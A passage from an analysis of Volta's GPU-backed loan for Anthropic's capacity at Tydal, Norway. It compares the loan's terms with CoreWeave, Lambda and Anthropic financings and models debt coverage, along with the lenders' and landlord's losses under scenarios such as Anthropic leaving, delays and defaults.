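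The same pattern held for smaller companies. Two weeks before Volta's sale, the cloud company Lambda borrowed at a fixed 6.78% on a loan backed by two investment-grade customers, according to *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

| Borrower and month in 2026 | Amount | Customers | Ratings | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March | $8.5 billion | Meta | A3 / A (low) | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed |
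| CoreWeave, May | $3.1 billion | Two below investment grade | Ba2 / BB+ | SOFR + 4.5 points |
| CoreWeave, August | $2.6 billion | Partly Anthropic | Ba2 / BB+ | SOFR + 5.5 points |
| Lambda, October | $1.0 billion | Two with investment grade | Baa1 / A (low) | 6.78% fixed |
| Volta, October | $5.0 billion | Reportedly Anthropic | None | SOFR + 6.5 points |
| CoreWeave, December | $4.35 billion | Meta | Investment grade | Benchmark + 3 points |

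CoreWeave's December loan is the closest match to Volta's in size and length. CoreWeave borrowed for six years against Nvidia chips and a contract with Meta, at 98.75 cents on the dollar, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). That article puts investors' offers at more than $10 billion, while EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) puts them at more than $8 billion. CoreWeave's banks were able to cut the margin during the sale, whereas Volta's banks had to improve their offer to investors.

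If Volta could borrow at CoreWeave's December margin, it would save about $130 million a year, or roughly 40 cents on each GPU-hour that it sells for $5.30. However, a company that gave Volta a backstop would have wanted something in return, similar to the rights to buy TeraWulf shares that Google received for its support at Lake Mariner. Volta's founders kept more of the company by having it pay more interest instead. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much Volta turns out to be worth.

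### What lenders think of Anthropic

Anthropic pays for most of its computing through other companies, so the rates on their loans give some idea of its own credit. The clearest evidence comes from the $34.5 billion that investors committed for its TPUs. Epoch AI describes three groups of lenders with different protection:

| Part of the loan | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment | Interest |
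|---|---|---|---|
| A1, $6 billion | Yes | First | 1 point above US Treasury yields |
| A2, $24 billion | Yes | First | 5.75% |
| B, $4.5 billion | No | After A1 and A2 | 8.5% |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease of the machines or have them sold. It then covers what the A1 and A2 investors are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* describes a narrower promise to cover interest payments. The B investors can rely only on Anthropic's payments and whatever is left from selling the machines.

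Investors were thus willing to rely on Anthropic without Broadcom's backing, but at a rate 2.75 points higher than the A2 investors receive. Part of that difference compensates them for being repaid last, so Broadcom's promise alone is worth less than 2.75 points. Epoch AI thinks the lenders are cautious because of Anthropic's short record. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, but lenders have not seen how the company copes with a bad year or a better rival.

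Volta's lenders are getting about 12%, even though no senior lenders appear to rank ahead of them, while the B investors are getting 8.5%. Both groups depend mainly on Anthropic's payments. Some of the extra 3.5 points must reflect the worse market in October, and the rest compensates for the risks of lending to Volta. The B investors' machines are leased directly to Anthropic. Volta has never run a large cluster, and at Tydal it must first install the machines in an unfinished building. Anthropic may not have to pay until the machines work.

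A comparison with CoreWeave suggests that lenders charged Volta a smaller premium for its inexperience. Volta pays one percentage point more in interest than CoreWeave did in August, and it sold its loan for two cents less on the dollar. The combined difference is about one and a half percentage points a year, though the market had also worsened in between. One might have expected a wider gap, because CoreWeave has hundreds of times as much experience with GPUs as Volta and had guaranteed its loan.

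Volta did have an advantage in the length of its customer contract. CoreWeave's August loan runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it last only about three on average (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*), so CoreWeave will have to find new customers before it has repaid the debt. Volta's loan and customer contract both last six years. As long as Anthropic keeps paying, Volta's lenders don't have to guess what a used Rubin GPU will earn in 2030.

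### Can the contract carry the debt?

Lenders usually measure a loan's safety by debt service cover, which is the project's yearly cash after running costs divided by the interest and principal due that year. At a cover of 1.0, all of that cash goes to the lenders. CoreWeave's August loan requires a cover of at least 1.35, so that cash could fall by about a quarter from that minimum and still cover the payments.

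Spread evenly over six years, Volta's $10 billion contract brings in about $1.67 billion a year. Rent averages $250 million a year, and electricity costs about $51 million a year unless Volta can pass the charge on. That leaves about $1.37 billion a year for everything else.

A loan of D dollars at interest rate r, repaid in equal instalments over n years, costs this much each year:

D × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

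Repaying $5 billion over six years would cost $1.02 billion a year at 6% interest, $1.11 billion at 9% and $1.18 billion at Volta's actual rate of about 11%. Debt service cover would be 1.34, 1.23 and 1.16 respectively, so Volta would fail CoreWeave's test at 11%.

But this calculation assumes Volta has spent the whole $5 billion. The $1.3 billion behind the letters of credit stays in an account, and Volta can use it to repay that part of the loan if Bitdeer releases the letters without drawing on them. Until then, that part costs Volta only the net interest, about $85 million a year. At 11%, the chip loan costs another $877 million a year. The total is $962 million, which gives a cover of 1.42.

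That is probably closer to what the lenders saw, but it leaves out staff, repairs, insurance and tax. For a site with several billion dollars of equipment, these could easily cost more than about $67 million a year, which would push cover below 1.35. Volta's debt therefore looks affordable, with a margin close to the one CoreWeave's lenders demanded.

Repayment speed matters as much as the interest rate. Volta's repayment schedule is not public. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave repays its guaranteed loans over about four and a half years, although it expects to use the machines for six. If Volta had to repay the chip loan that quickly, the yearly cost would rise to $1.17 billion and cover would drop to 1.16. Volta can't earn the full $1.67 billion until the second phase is running, probably in spring 2027, but the six-year loan started around October. The lenders may have agreed to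 wait for principal until then, or Volta may be using part of the equity to pay the first months' interest.

It is unclear whether all $10 billion of the customer contract is for Tydal, but the same arithmetic suggests that most of it probably is. If a fifth were for other sites, Tydal would earn $1.33 billion a year, and cover would be only 1.07 before operating costs. Investors would be unlikely to lend $5 billion on those terms, even at 11%, unless they also had a claim on Volta's income from elsewhere.

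At a cover of 1.42, about $400 million a year remains after debt payments. Staff and the other costs come out of this, and the equity investors get the rest. If those costs are $100 million a year and the investors put in $1.4 billion, the middle of the estimated range, they would get their money back in a little under five years. Most of their profit would come from the last year of the contract and any income from the machines afterwards.

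## Who bears the loss if something goes wrong

The equity investors' profit depends heavily on years for which Volta has announced no customer. Anthropic's six-year contract will probably end in the first half of 2033, but Volta cannot leave the halls at Tydal until about the start of 2037. The Next Web wrote that lenders would ask about this gap before anything else. TheEnergyMag noted that the companies had disclosed no customer arrangements for after Anthropic's contract ends.

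Both criticisms are fair, but the lenders on the chip loan are less exposed to the gap than Volta and Bitdeer. The loan falls due around October 2032, a few months before Anthropic's last payment. If Volta repays it in steady instalments, the lenders will be repaid before anyone has to look for a new customer. If the schedule leaves a large final payment, Volta will have to refinance it with only a few months of contracted income left, and the lenders will share the risk.

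### If Anthropic leaves after six years

Volta would owe Bitdeer about $1.16 billion in rent for years seven to ten. The project's owners would lose first, because the rent comes out of money they would otherwise receive.

The rent in those years rises from $191 to $209 a month for each kilowatt of IT capacity, and averages $200. To break even, Volta would have to charge that average to a new tenant that brought its own computers and paid for its own electricity. This is a quarter more than Volta's own starting rent of $160. If similar halls still rented for $160 in 2033, Volta would lose about $230 million over the four years. At $100 it would lose about $580 million, and if the halls stood empty it would lose the full $1.16 billion. It is unclear whether the lease allows Volta to sublet.

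Volta could also keep the old machines and sell their capacity to someone else. It would then need about $304 per kilowatt a month to cover $200 for rent, $35 for electricity, and $69 for staff, repairs and other costs, if that last group totals $100 million a year. Anthropic pays nearly $1,150 per kilowatt a month if the whole contract is for Tydal, so Volta could cut the price by almost three quarters and still cover these costs.

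Anthropic can also work out that, once Volta has repaid the chip loan, Volta is better off accepting any price that covers electricity and staff than switching the machines off, because it owes the rent either way. Anthropic could therefore demand a very low price for a renewal, unless Volta has another bidder. Anthropic may also have an option to renew on terms already agreed, which would limit what Volta could gain from a shortage.

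Anthropic does sign long leases on buildings. Chen (2026), in *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B*, reported that Anthropic will lease a campus in Kentucky directly from TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, for 20 years. At Tydal it is renting the computers as well, and six years is already a long time to commit to one generation of chips. It might therefore want to keep the Norwegian halls and have Volta fill them with newer machines. But the Kentucky lease is worth about $950 million a year, more than three times Volta's average rent, and with campuses of that size, Anthropic might decide that a smaller site in rural Norway is not worth keeping.

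The $1.3 billion of letters of credit would cover slightly more than this rent. Mark Palmer's estimate in The Block is that they would cover about four and a half years of average rent. The letters would move the loss from Bitdeer to the loan investors whose cash backs them.

Those investors expect that cash back in October 2032, just before the risky years, seven to ten, begin. If Volta could not replace the cash while its only customer at the site was leaving, Bitdeer could probably draw the full amount before the letters expired. The investors would then lose money because of years seven to ten, even though their loan should have ended before those years began. Neither company has published the letters' expiry dates or said whether the amount shrinks over time.

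It is also unclear whether Volta's parent company guarantees the rent. Without a guarantee, the parent could let its Norwegian subsidiary go bankrupt in 2033, leaving Bitdeer with only the letters of credit and empty halls. That would still be expensive for the parent, which is reportedly the borrower and would owe the loan investors whatever Bitdeer had drawn on the letters.

### What could a six-year-old GPU earn?

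The table shows whether income from the old machines could cover the rent in years seven to ten. It assumes that the market price starts at $5.30 per GPU-hour, the average price under the customer contract, and falls by the same percentage each year. It also assumes that Volta sells 80% of the available GPU-hours and spends $151 million a year on electricity, staff and repairs.

| Yearly fall in price | Price in year 7 | Price in year 10 | Volta's result over years 7–10 |
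|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.82 | $2.05 | Gain of $0.7 billion |
| 15% | $2.00 | $1.23 | Loss of $0.2 billion |
| 20% | $1.39 | $0.71 | Loss of $0.7 billion |
| 30% | $0.62 | $0.21 | Loss of $1.2 billion |

Volta breaks even if prices fall by about 14% a year. If they fell by 30% a year, it would switch the machines off after year seven, because an hour would then earn less than the 60 cents it costs to provide. The loss would be roughly equal to the rent. The starting price is uncertain. If customers with shorter contracts pay much more than $5.30 in 2027, prices could fall faster than the table shows before Volta loses money.

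Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin generates text at a tenth of the GB200's cost supports the case for a faster fall in prices. If a successor repeated that gain and anyone could buy it, a Rubin GPU-hour would have to sell for about 53 cents to compete, and Volta would do better to turn the machines off. Nvidia will probably release several generations before 2033, so the gain could be spread across them.

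Falling demand can also lower GPU prices, as it may have done for Genesis Cloud's gaming cards. Demand for data-centre chips is steadier, but it could also weaken. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* reported that the price of insuring the debt of the cloud company Oracle had reached a record of about $212,000 a year for $10 million of bonds. Traders were trying to work out whether cheap Chinese models would make supplying computing capacity less profitable. This is only weak evidence that GPU prices will fall, because Oracle's heavy borrowing also contributes to the high price of the insurance, and cheaper models may lead people to use more AI.

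However, an old chip that can't match a new one is still worth running if it earns more than its running costs, for example by serving smaller models or processing documents overnight. Buyers also care less about efficiency when computing capacity is scarce. According to TheEnergyMag, Bitdeer's small AI cloud had 95% of its GPUs in use in June. That indicates strong demand in 2026, but it is a poor guide to demand for old chips in 2033.

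CoreWeave's August loan is better evidence, because lenders risked $2.6 billion on what GPUs will earn in later years. The loan runs about two years longer than the contracts behind it, which average three years. CoreWeave may renew those contracts or rent the machines to others, subject to conditions. CoreWeave (2026) called the loan a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's GPUs. It also said that shorter contracts often have higher prices, which would bring in more cash before the uncertain years.

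The lenders charged a lot to take the risk. The Energy Mag reported that the banks first discussed a margin of 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points and a price of 99 cents on the dollar, but ended at 5.5 points and 97 cents. CoreWeave said investors had wanted to lend more than it sought. Both accounts can be true, because almost any loan will attract enough lenders if it pays them enough. The margin is higher than on CoreWeave's May loan partly because customers could leave after three years and partly because the market was worse.

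CoreWeave's lenders are relying on machines between three and five years old, and CoreWeave also guaranteed the loan. Volta's uncovered years run from when its machines are six years old until they are ten, and CoreWeave expects to use its own machines for only about six years. The August loan therefore makes it more plausible that a Rubin GPU will still earn good money in 2031, but it provides almost no evidence about 2035.

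Volta could give up on the machines and sell them. At a tenth of Morgan Stanley's estimated price for new racks, the sale would raise $390 million, enough to pay a third of the remaining rent. Volta could then borrow again to install new computers, if it found a customer to support the loan.

The halls may also be out of date by then. Bitdeer was already planning in August to change the design of its unfinished AI data centre at Wenatchee to suit newer Nvidia GPUs. Tydal has modern liquid cooling, but a rack in 2033 could need more power and cooling than the site's equipment can deliver to it. It is unclear whether Volta or Bitdeer would pay for a refit, and neither would be keen to, because Volta could leave in year ten.

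If chips are scarce in 2033, Volta will find customers for its old GPUs. If chips are plentiful but powered buildings are scarce, companies will want the halls for newer machines, and Volta could sublet them for more than it pays in rent. Volta would be in serious trouble only if both were plentiful, which would mean that the industry had built more than anyone needed. Other industries have had such a surplus after an investment boom, so lenders and landlords are right to ask for protection against one.

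### If the site opens late

A delay could come from the building, the supply of Vera Rubin systems, or Volta's own installation and testing. In each case, Volta's first cost would be interest on a loan for machines that are not yet earning revenue.

Interest on the chip loan, at about 11%, comes to $34 million a month, less whatever Volta earns on money it has not yet spent. The loan behind the letters of credit costs another $7 million a month after subtracting the interest earned on the blocked cash. A six-month delay to the whole site could therefore cost nearly $250 million, almost as much as Volta raised in its first two funding rounds. The project's equity would normally absorb this, perhaps through a reserve set aside at the lenders' request. Whether Volta has such a reserve is not public.

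CoreWeave reduces this cost by drawing its loans gradually. It said it designed its May loan to match the schedule for installing the machines. For the August loan, it pays a fee of only 0.5% a year on money it has not yet drawn, according to The Energy Mag. On a loan the size of Volta's chip loan, that fee would be about $1.5 million a month. The lenders also don't test CoreWeave's debt service cover until the drawing period ends or the end of 2026, whichever comes first.

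Volta may have a similar arrangement, but reports on its loan do not mention one. Investors in leveraged loans usually lend the full amount at closing. If they did so here, Volta has been paying interest on the full loan since then, months before the first customer payment.

If the customer contract has a fixed end date, the income lost to a delay matters more than the interest. The whole site should bring in about $139 million a month, and Volta would never recover the income from the months it missed. If Anthropic's six years instead start only when the machines pass their tests, a month's delay moves that month's income to 2033, but the loan still falls due in 2032. With full payments from April 2027, Volta would receive about 66 months of income before the loan is due, and each month of delay would remove one.

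Who else loses money depends on who causes the delay. If Bitdeer hands over the halls late, it presumably collects no rent for them, a loss of about $19 million a month if the whole site is late. If the halls are ready but Dell's systems are late, Volta probably owes the rent as well as the interest, because its subsidiary signed a lease for the halls and a landlord has little reason to postpone rent when a tenant's supplier is late.

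Companies in Volta's position usually try to sign "back-to-back" contracts, in which a supplier's penalties for delay match those the company owes its own customer. If Volta owed Anthropic $1 million for each late day and could recover the same amount from whoever caused the delay, it would lose little. But suppliers cap their penalties well below the customer's loss. A landlord who expects $19 million a month in rent would be unlikely to agree to compensate a tenant for $139 million. Bitdeer is also short of cash, so even if it promised generous compensation, it might not be able to pay in full, although Volta could perhaps deduct the money from later rent.

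Contracts of this kind often contain a long-stop date, after which the customer can cancel if the supplier still hasn't delivered. If the delay were long enough, Volta could then lose the whole contract instead of a few months of it. The lenders would be left with new machines and no customer, although it should be easier to find another customer for new Vera Rubin systems than for six-year-old ones. Neither Volta nor Bitdeer has published a long-stop date or any penalty for late delivery.

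The only published right of this kind is Bitdeer's right to end the lease over missed credit-support deadlines, and the October loan sale made a missed deadline unlikely. Because the lease was conditional at first, Volta could try to match the dates in its contracts before it committed to the rent, and its lawyers presumably did.

Bitdeer's chief financial officer, Michael Potter, told analysts on the August call that the company can mine cryptocurrency at a site until the AI data centre there is ready. At Tydal, however, workers have been removing the mining machines since the spring, so a delay leaves the converted halls without income. Fire is also a risk. In August Bitdeer was still rebuilding two burnt buildings at Massillon, although it had recovered a significant part of the cost from a supplier's insurance. Insurance can pay for a new building, but Volta would need separate cover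 for income lost during the rebuilding.

Anthropic would lose a small part of the capacity it had planned on, and could replace some of it with expensive short-term rentals.

### If Anthropic cannot pay

Anthropic could run short of money long before 2033 if its sales stopped growing, given the size of its other commitments. Volta would then have a legal claim for the missing payments. The Energy Mag cites reports that CoreWeave's August loan rests on take-or-pay agreements, which require the customer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Volta's contract may have the same requirement, but if Anthropic went bankrupt, Volta would recover only what the other creditors left, and some of them would be owed very large sums.

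Volta would therefore have to find new customers at once. If Anthropic stopped paying after two years, and Volta then sold 80% of its GPU-hours at the market price of $3 each, its income in the third year would be $757 million. Volta would use that money roughly as follows if it repaid the chip loan in equal yearly instalments.

| Claim | Due in year 3 | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, staff and repairs | $151 million | $151 million |
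| Rent to Bitdeer | $246 million | $246 million |
| Interest and principal to lenders | $962 million | $360 million |
| Equity investors | Whatever is left | Nothing |

The equity investors lose first, as they agreed to. The lenders come next and receive less than two fifths of what they are owed.

Rent comes ahead of debt in this example because Bitdeer, the landlord, can end the lease if nobody pays the rent, and GPUs without power and cooling earn nothing. Lenders normally hold a claim on the machines and the customer contract, and Bitdeer does not, but lenders who want to keep the site running still have to let Volta pay the rent first or pay it themselves. They usually sign an agreement with the landlord that gives them notice of a missed payment and time to cover it. No such agreement at Tydal is public, though it would be surprising if JPMorgan and Goldman had sold the loan without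 one.

The lenders could instead seize the machines and sell them, but this would protect them much better near the end of the loan than at the start. If Volta repays the chip loan in equal instalments, it would still owe about $2.7 billion after two years, or 70% of what the racks would cost new at Morgan Stanley's price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much for two-year-old equipment that had to be dismantled in Norway. The debt would fall to 55% of the price of new racks after three years and 39% after four.

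If the lenders gave up on the site, Bitdeer could also draw on the letters of credit, which are backed by cash from the same $5 billion loan. Investors who hold both parts could lose on the machines and the blocked cash at the same time. The ranking between the two parts is not public.

If Anthropic failed, Volta would also find it harder to attract new customers. TheEnergyMag reported that in April Anthropic arranged to use up to five gigawatts of Amazon's capacity and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, together about 70 times the IT capacity at Tydal. If Anthropic could no longer pay for it, much of this capacity would come onto the market just as Volta was trying to sell its own, so the $3 in the example could easily be too high.

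This is why lenders look closely at the customer. Friedman noted in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that CoreWeave's March and May loans had the same arrangers and structure. The May loan's higher margin is therefore most likely due to the weaker customers behind it. If lenders had relied mainly on the GPUs' resale value, the customer would have mattered much less.

### If Volta fails and Anthropic can still pay

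Volta could also fail because its other projects went badly or because it couldn't keep the computers running. A failure caused by other projects would do little harm at Tydal if a separate project company held the lease, the computers and the customer contract. Creditors of the other projects could not normally seize that company's assets, and Anthropic's payments would still go towards the debt on the Tydal computers.

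Lenders and rating agencies give a lot of weight to this kind of separation. *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*, from Moody's, describes the agency's rating of WULF Compute, a company that exists only to own data centres in New York. Moody's focused on how durable and predictable the contracted income was and how well the contracts protected it. CoreWeave obtained its investment-grade loan in March through a separate subsidiary, on terms that gave the lenders no claim on the parent. A project company at Tydal could likewise be a better credit than Volta, the start-up that created it, and it would then matter little that Volta was founded only in January.

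But if the parent is the borrower, as The Business Times reported, a costly mistake in Texas could hurt the lenders in Norway, although income from Texas could also help them if Tydal did badly.

Legal separation also doesn't protect lenders from operating failures, such as a broken pump or a stalled network. WULF Compute is mainly a landlord whose tenants are responsible for their own computers, while Volta sells working GPUs. If too many of those GPUs are out of order, Anthropic may owe less or may be able to cancel, which would hurt the lenders. Volta's short history matters a great deal for this risk. CoreWeave's subsidiaries also need someone to run their machines, but CoreWeave has been in business since 2017.

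Lenders usually protect themselves with a right to step in and appoint another operator. Plausible candidates for Tydal include Bitdeer, which has its own AI cloud, and Dell, which is providing support there. But a replacement would need time to learn the system and might want more money than Volta accepted. Anthropic could complain about any poor service in the meantime.

On the August call, an analyst asked how Bitdeer had chosen Volta. Haris Basit, Bitdeer's chief strategy officer, cited the customer Volta had found, its innovative approach to the capital markets and its speed. Earlier on the call, he had said that Bitdeer assessed Volta's technical ability to install GPUs on a large scale and the quality and enforceability of its credit support. The assessment of credit support had a firmer basis, because Bitdeer could check a bank's promise in August, while Volta had not yet run a large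 cluster that Bitdeer could inspect.

If Volta failed after two years and nobody took over the lease, about $2.2 billion of the rent up to year ten would still be unpaid. The letters would cover roughly 60% of that, and Bitdeer could let the halls to someone else. Returning them to bitcoin mining would earn far less, and Bitdeer would have to reinstall the machines.

Anthropic would probably lose the least money, provided it pays as it uses the machines. If it has paid in advance, the lenders could be repaid before it gets a refund. As long as it kept paying, the lenders and Bitdeer would have good reason to keep the site open for it. It could offer to deal with them directly, as it already does with TeraWulf in Kentucky, and might end up with the same computers at a lower price.
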